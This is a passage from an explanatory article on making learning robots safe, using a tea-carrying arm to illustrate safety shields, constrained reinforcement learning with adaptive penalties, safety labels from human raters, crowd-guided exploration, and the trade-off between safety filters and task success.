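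| | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Random targets: episodes with a dangerous collision | About 20% | None |
| Random targets: episodes that reached the target | About 65% | About 65% |
| Person on the direct route: episodes with a dangerous collision | Almost all early in training, about 25% later | None |
| Person on the direct route: reaching the target | Never learned to | Learned to go round the person |

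With random targets, about 10% of the shielded arm's episodes ended when the person walked into the stationary arm. Another 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the way. Thumm and Althoff also gave the unshielded arm a large penalty for collisions, but this did not improve its training.

For an arm carrying tea, the person's assumed speed matters more than the arm's. An arm moving at 40 cm per second that brakes at 4 metres per second squared stops in a tenth of a second. In that time the arm moves 2 cm, and a person moving at 2 metres per second covers 20 cm. The arm therefore needs 22 cm of room plus an allowance for tracking error, which permits the slow path at 30 cm and rules out the 2 cm pass. If a full cup limits braking to 1 metre per second squared, stopping takes 0.4 seconds and the required distance, before that allowance, rises to 88 cm. To pass the person at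 30 cm, the arm would have to slow to about 14 cm per second.

It is sensible to define safety as being stationary at contact if a robot arm isn't holding anything hot. An arm holding a cup of tea also needs a limit on how close the cup can get to a person, or a lid on the cup, because someone can get scalded by leaning into it even when it is stationary.

A shield lets testers measure tracking errors and stopping times with a dummy, thousands of times if necessary, instead of waiting for scalds. They still have to check that the model includes everything that matters, because a shield can keep a robot out of any state marked "collision" but cannot correct a camera that fails to recognise a sleeping cat.

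Software can also correct a policy after training. In *Towards Online Safety Corrections for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, Spalter, Roberts and Hiatt (2024) trained a simulated arm to carry an object across a table, then added a block it had never encountered.

| Position of the block | Collisions without correction | Collisions with correction | Task success with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
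| In the middle | 100% | 0% | 83% |
| Partly in the way | 86% | 0% | 100% |
| Further off | 32% | 0% | 100% |

Without correction, the arm always completed its task, even in the condition where it hit the block every time. The correction keeps the arm at least 1.5 cm from obstacles. That distance is fine for a wooden block, but the same setting would let the tea arm pass 2 cm from someone's shoulder.

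### Maximising ratings under a limit

Constrained learning trains the robot to maximise its expected rating while keeping its expected *cost*, a measurement of danger, below a fixed limit. For the tea arm, the cost could be 1 for any trip that brings the cup within 10 cm of a person and 0 for any other trip.

The usual method turns the limit into a penalty whose weight, λ, adjusts itself:

score = rating − λ × cost

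λ ← λ + step size × (average cost − limit), but never below 0

Suppose raters prefer the fast path because the tea arrives sooner:

| Path | Predicted rating | Chance of passing within 10 cm | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.805 | 0.615 |
| Slow | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.699 | 0.697 |

The slow path scores higher when 0.7 − 0.01λ is greater than 0.9 − 0.95λ, which happens once λ exceeds about 0.21. Nobody has to guess this number in advance. The fast path's cost is far above the limit, so λ keeps rising until the arm switches to the slow path, even if the raters still prefer speed.

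But the limit applies only to the average. If the designer allows close passes on 5% of trips, the highest-rated policy takes the fast path about once in every 23 trips and the slow path otherwise. This meets the limit exactly, yet the robot still passes 2 cm from the person in the chair every few days. Lowering the limit to 1% would rule out the fast path in this example.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that the standard methods don't guarantee that any single run is safe, and that estimation errors can push even the average over the limit. *VLSA* (2025) argues on similar grounds that robots also need explicit limits while operating.

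Measuring closeness instead of scalds makes the average easier to estimate. If one in 50 trips on the fast path causes a scald, 100 trips would produce about two scalds, or quite possibly none. The same trips would produce about 95 close passes, so the software would learn which path is dangerous long before anyone was scalded.

### Robot foundation models trained with limits

Training robots only to succeed at tasks does not seem to make them safe. In one group of five kitchen policies that Fan and colleagues tested, success rates ranged from 43% to 82%, but every policy broke a safety rule in about half of its attempts.

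Zhang and colleagues applied constrained learning to a robot foundation model, the same type of system as Nvidia's GR00T. They compared it with FLaRe, a similar model trained further for task success only. They measured safety by counting violations, and one attempt can include many.

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success with a safety limit | Cost, FLaRe | Cost with a safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
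| Find an object | 82% | 87% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91% | 93% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and fetch an object | 61% | 64% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Total safety cost fell by 84% and success rose slightly. An adjustable penalty also worked better than fixed ones, because every fixed penalty that kept the cost within the limit led to a lower success rate. When Zhang and colleagues set practically impossible tasks, the constrained robot averaged 2.2 violations per attempt, while FLaRe averaged about 72 because it kept bumping into things.

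Eight violations per fetch is still far too many for a home. The researchers set the limit at 20% of the cost FLaRe settled at. That is a reasonable target for an experiment, but it doesn't establish how much danger a household should accept. They also ran the constrained robot on physical hardware, where it avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation, but they did not report violation rates for those runs.

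*SafeDojo* (2026) moves the dangerous part of training into predicted video. An AI model generates footage of what would happen if the robot made a certain movement, and another network estimates the probability of contact, which training uses as its measure of danger. On obstacle layouts like those used in training, the robot completed 53% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45% for Zhang and colleagues' method and 39% for the policy both started from. On new layouts, the two methods were practically equal, at just under 50%. In a small test on physical robots, SafeDojo's figure was 70%.

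Putting more weight on safety did not always help. In one task, raising the initial penalty weight from 0.2 to 0.6 cut the rate of safe success from 58% to 26%, because the robot completed far fewer attempts. *SafeDojo* also learns only from collision labels, which contain no information about force or distance, so a tea arm trained this way would receive no penalty for a 2 cm near miss.

Measured limits can take the rater's place in a preference comparison. Fan and colleagues collected 607 pairs of successful attempts from the same starting positions, one safe and one unsafe by their measurements, and trained a policy to prefer the safe one. A rater who looked only at the result would have had no reason to choose between the two. After training, the share of attempts without a violation rose from 85% to 91% on average, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

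### Learning the cost from safety labels

People can also help decide what counts as a cost. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) covers the case where designers can write down the reward for the task but not the cost. An evaluator views a whole attempt in segments and judges whether each one is safe, and the software infers from these judgments which states are unsafe. In the tea example, someone could mark only the second around the closest pass as unsafe, which also reduces the credit assignment problem.

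Kazantzidis and colleagues also asked about safety separately, but merged the answers into a single preference label. A separate cost with its own limit gives a worried minority more influence. Suppose 30% of raters call the fast path unsafe and 2% say the same of the slow one. The fast path would easily win an ordinary vote. But if the software uses these percentages as costs and the designer sets the limit at 2%, only the slow path is acceptable. However, a few nervous raters can also rule out a harmless movement. If nobody objects to the close pass, its cost is zero, and raising the penalty weight has no effect.

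In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) reduce the question to one yes-or-no label for each rollout: did anything unsafe happen? A lay rater could answer that. An AI model that interprets images then scores every frame on several points, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it. The software combines these scores into a severity ρ and fits it to the labels:

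P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aρ + b)))

Each frame gets a safety margin of −(aρ + b), which is positive if the frame looks safe. This turns a crude answer about a whole trip into a graded safety estimate for each frame.

The software then estimates the smallest margin the robot would reach from its current position if it behaved as safely as possible. The robot trains only for the task while that estimate is comfortably positive, and only to get back to safety otherwise. Because the estimate depends on the worst moment, several seconds of harmless movement cannot offset one close pass, as they could if the margins were averaged.

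Tayal and Nambi tested the method in five simulated environments and compared it with Zhang and colleagues' approach. In all five, violations fell by between 21% and 74% and safe success rose, but only to between 32% and 68%.

Tayal and Nambi also tried replacing the graded margins with plain collision labels. Safe success fell from 54% to 31% for a small wheeled robot and from 45% to 25% for an arm. Both robots also committed fewer violations, so they had mainly become too cautious. But the plain labels did better on a fetching task (60% against 49%). Learned margins also bring back the counting problem, because a robot has to come close to danger fairly often to learn where it begins. Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that this is hard to ensure when unsafe events are very rare.

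### A crowd that guides the search

Another way to protect a robot from bad feedback is to give raters a task in which mistakes waste time but don't change the goal. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) did this in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* with a method called HuGE (Human Guided Exploration). They recruited 109 non-experts in 13 countries to help a simulated robot learn kitchen tasks. For each answer, a participant chose which of two situations the robot had reached was closer to the goal. The researchers suggested 30 answers per person, which took under two minutes, and collected 2,678 in all.

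The answers train a model that estimates how far each situation is from the goal. The robot then picks a situation to return to, with

probability ∝ exp(−α × estimated distance to the goal)

and explores from there by moving at random. The constant α sets how far the software trusts the crowd. With α = 1, if people wrongly judge a dead end to be one unit closer than a promising position, the robot goes to the dead end 2.7 times as often, but it still visits the other one.

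The policy learns without using the crowd's answers. The software treats wherever the robot ends up as if it had been the goal, and trains the policy to repeat the movements that led there. Over time, the robot learns to reach many places, including the one the designer wanted. When Torne and colleagues added large amounts of noise to simulated answers, learning took longer but still succeeded. In their simulated tasks, the method also beat one that used the same kind of comparison as a reward. Physical robots learned a pick-and-place task with about 130 answers over 20 hours, and a drawing task with 150 answers over 6 hours.

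APPLE, which uses praise to choose among a planner's settings, limits raters' influence in a similar way. But a fixed goal does not rule out unsafe ways of reaching it. If the goal is a cup on the table, both tea paths reach it, and HuGE would learn from either. Random exploration with hot tea near a person would itself be dangerous, so a tea-serving arm that learned this way would need a shield from the start.

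### Objections to relying on limits

A limit depends on the quality of its sensors and of the written rule. Lay raters cannot supply a force limit, but they can help decide where a rule should apply. Fan and colleagues suspended their rule against tilting objects for the task of putting a bottle in a wine rack, which requires tilting the bottle. When the task was to move an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful attempt by every policy broke some rule. Either the task requires the contact that the rule forbids, or the rule is too strict. A resident can say whether a scraped drawer matters, but not whether the same force would injure someone's hand.

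Homes also contain hazards that no standard lists, such as an oxygen tube across the floor or a grandfather who stands up without warning. Lay feedback helps most with these hazards, because residents know about them when engineers don't. Residents can describe them to the robot or stop it when it gets too close, and Feldman and colleagues' method can turn a few dozen stops into an alarm. A developer can then convert the warning into a measurable limit, such as a minimum distance from the tube. Deliberate testing is still needed, because residents can't warn the robot about dangers they have never noticed.

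The most practical objection to strict limits is that they can keep a robot from doing its job. *SafeDojo* tested AEGIS, the safety filter from *VLSA*, on a robot policy. With the filter, the share of tasks completed fell from 52% to 32%, and the share completed without a collision fell from 39% to 29%. AEGIS was a competing method in this comparison, and more careful tuning might have helped, but the result shows that a filter could make a robot less useful without making it safer overall.

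Raters can report this problem reliably because anyone can tell when tea is cold. The developer should not shorten the safety distance in response to their complaints, but can improve the hardware if even the best permitted path is too slow. For example, a cup holder that stays level during hard braking might help more than another thousand ratings. In the earlier calculation, cutting the stopping time from 0.4 to 0.1 seconds reduced the distance the arm needed from 88 cm to 22 cm.
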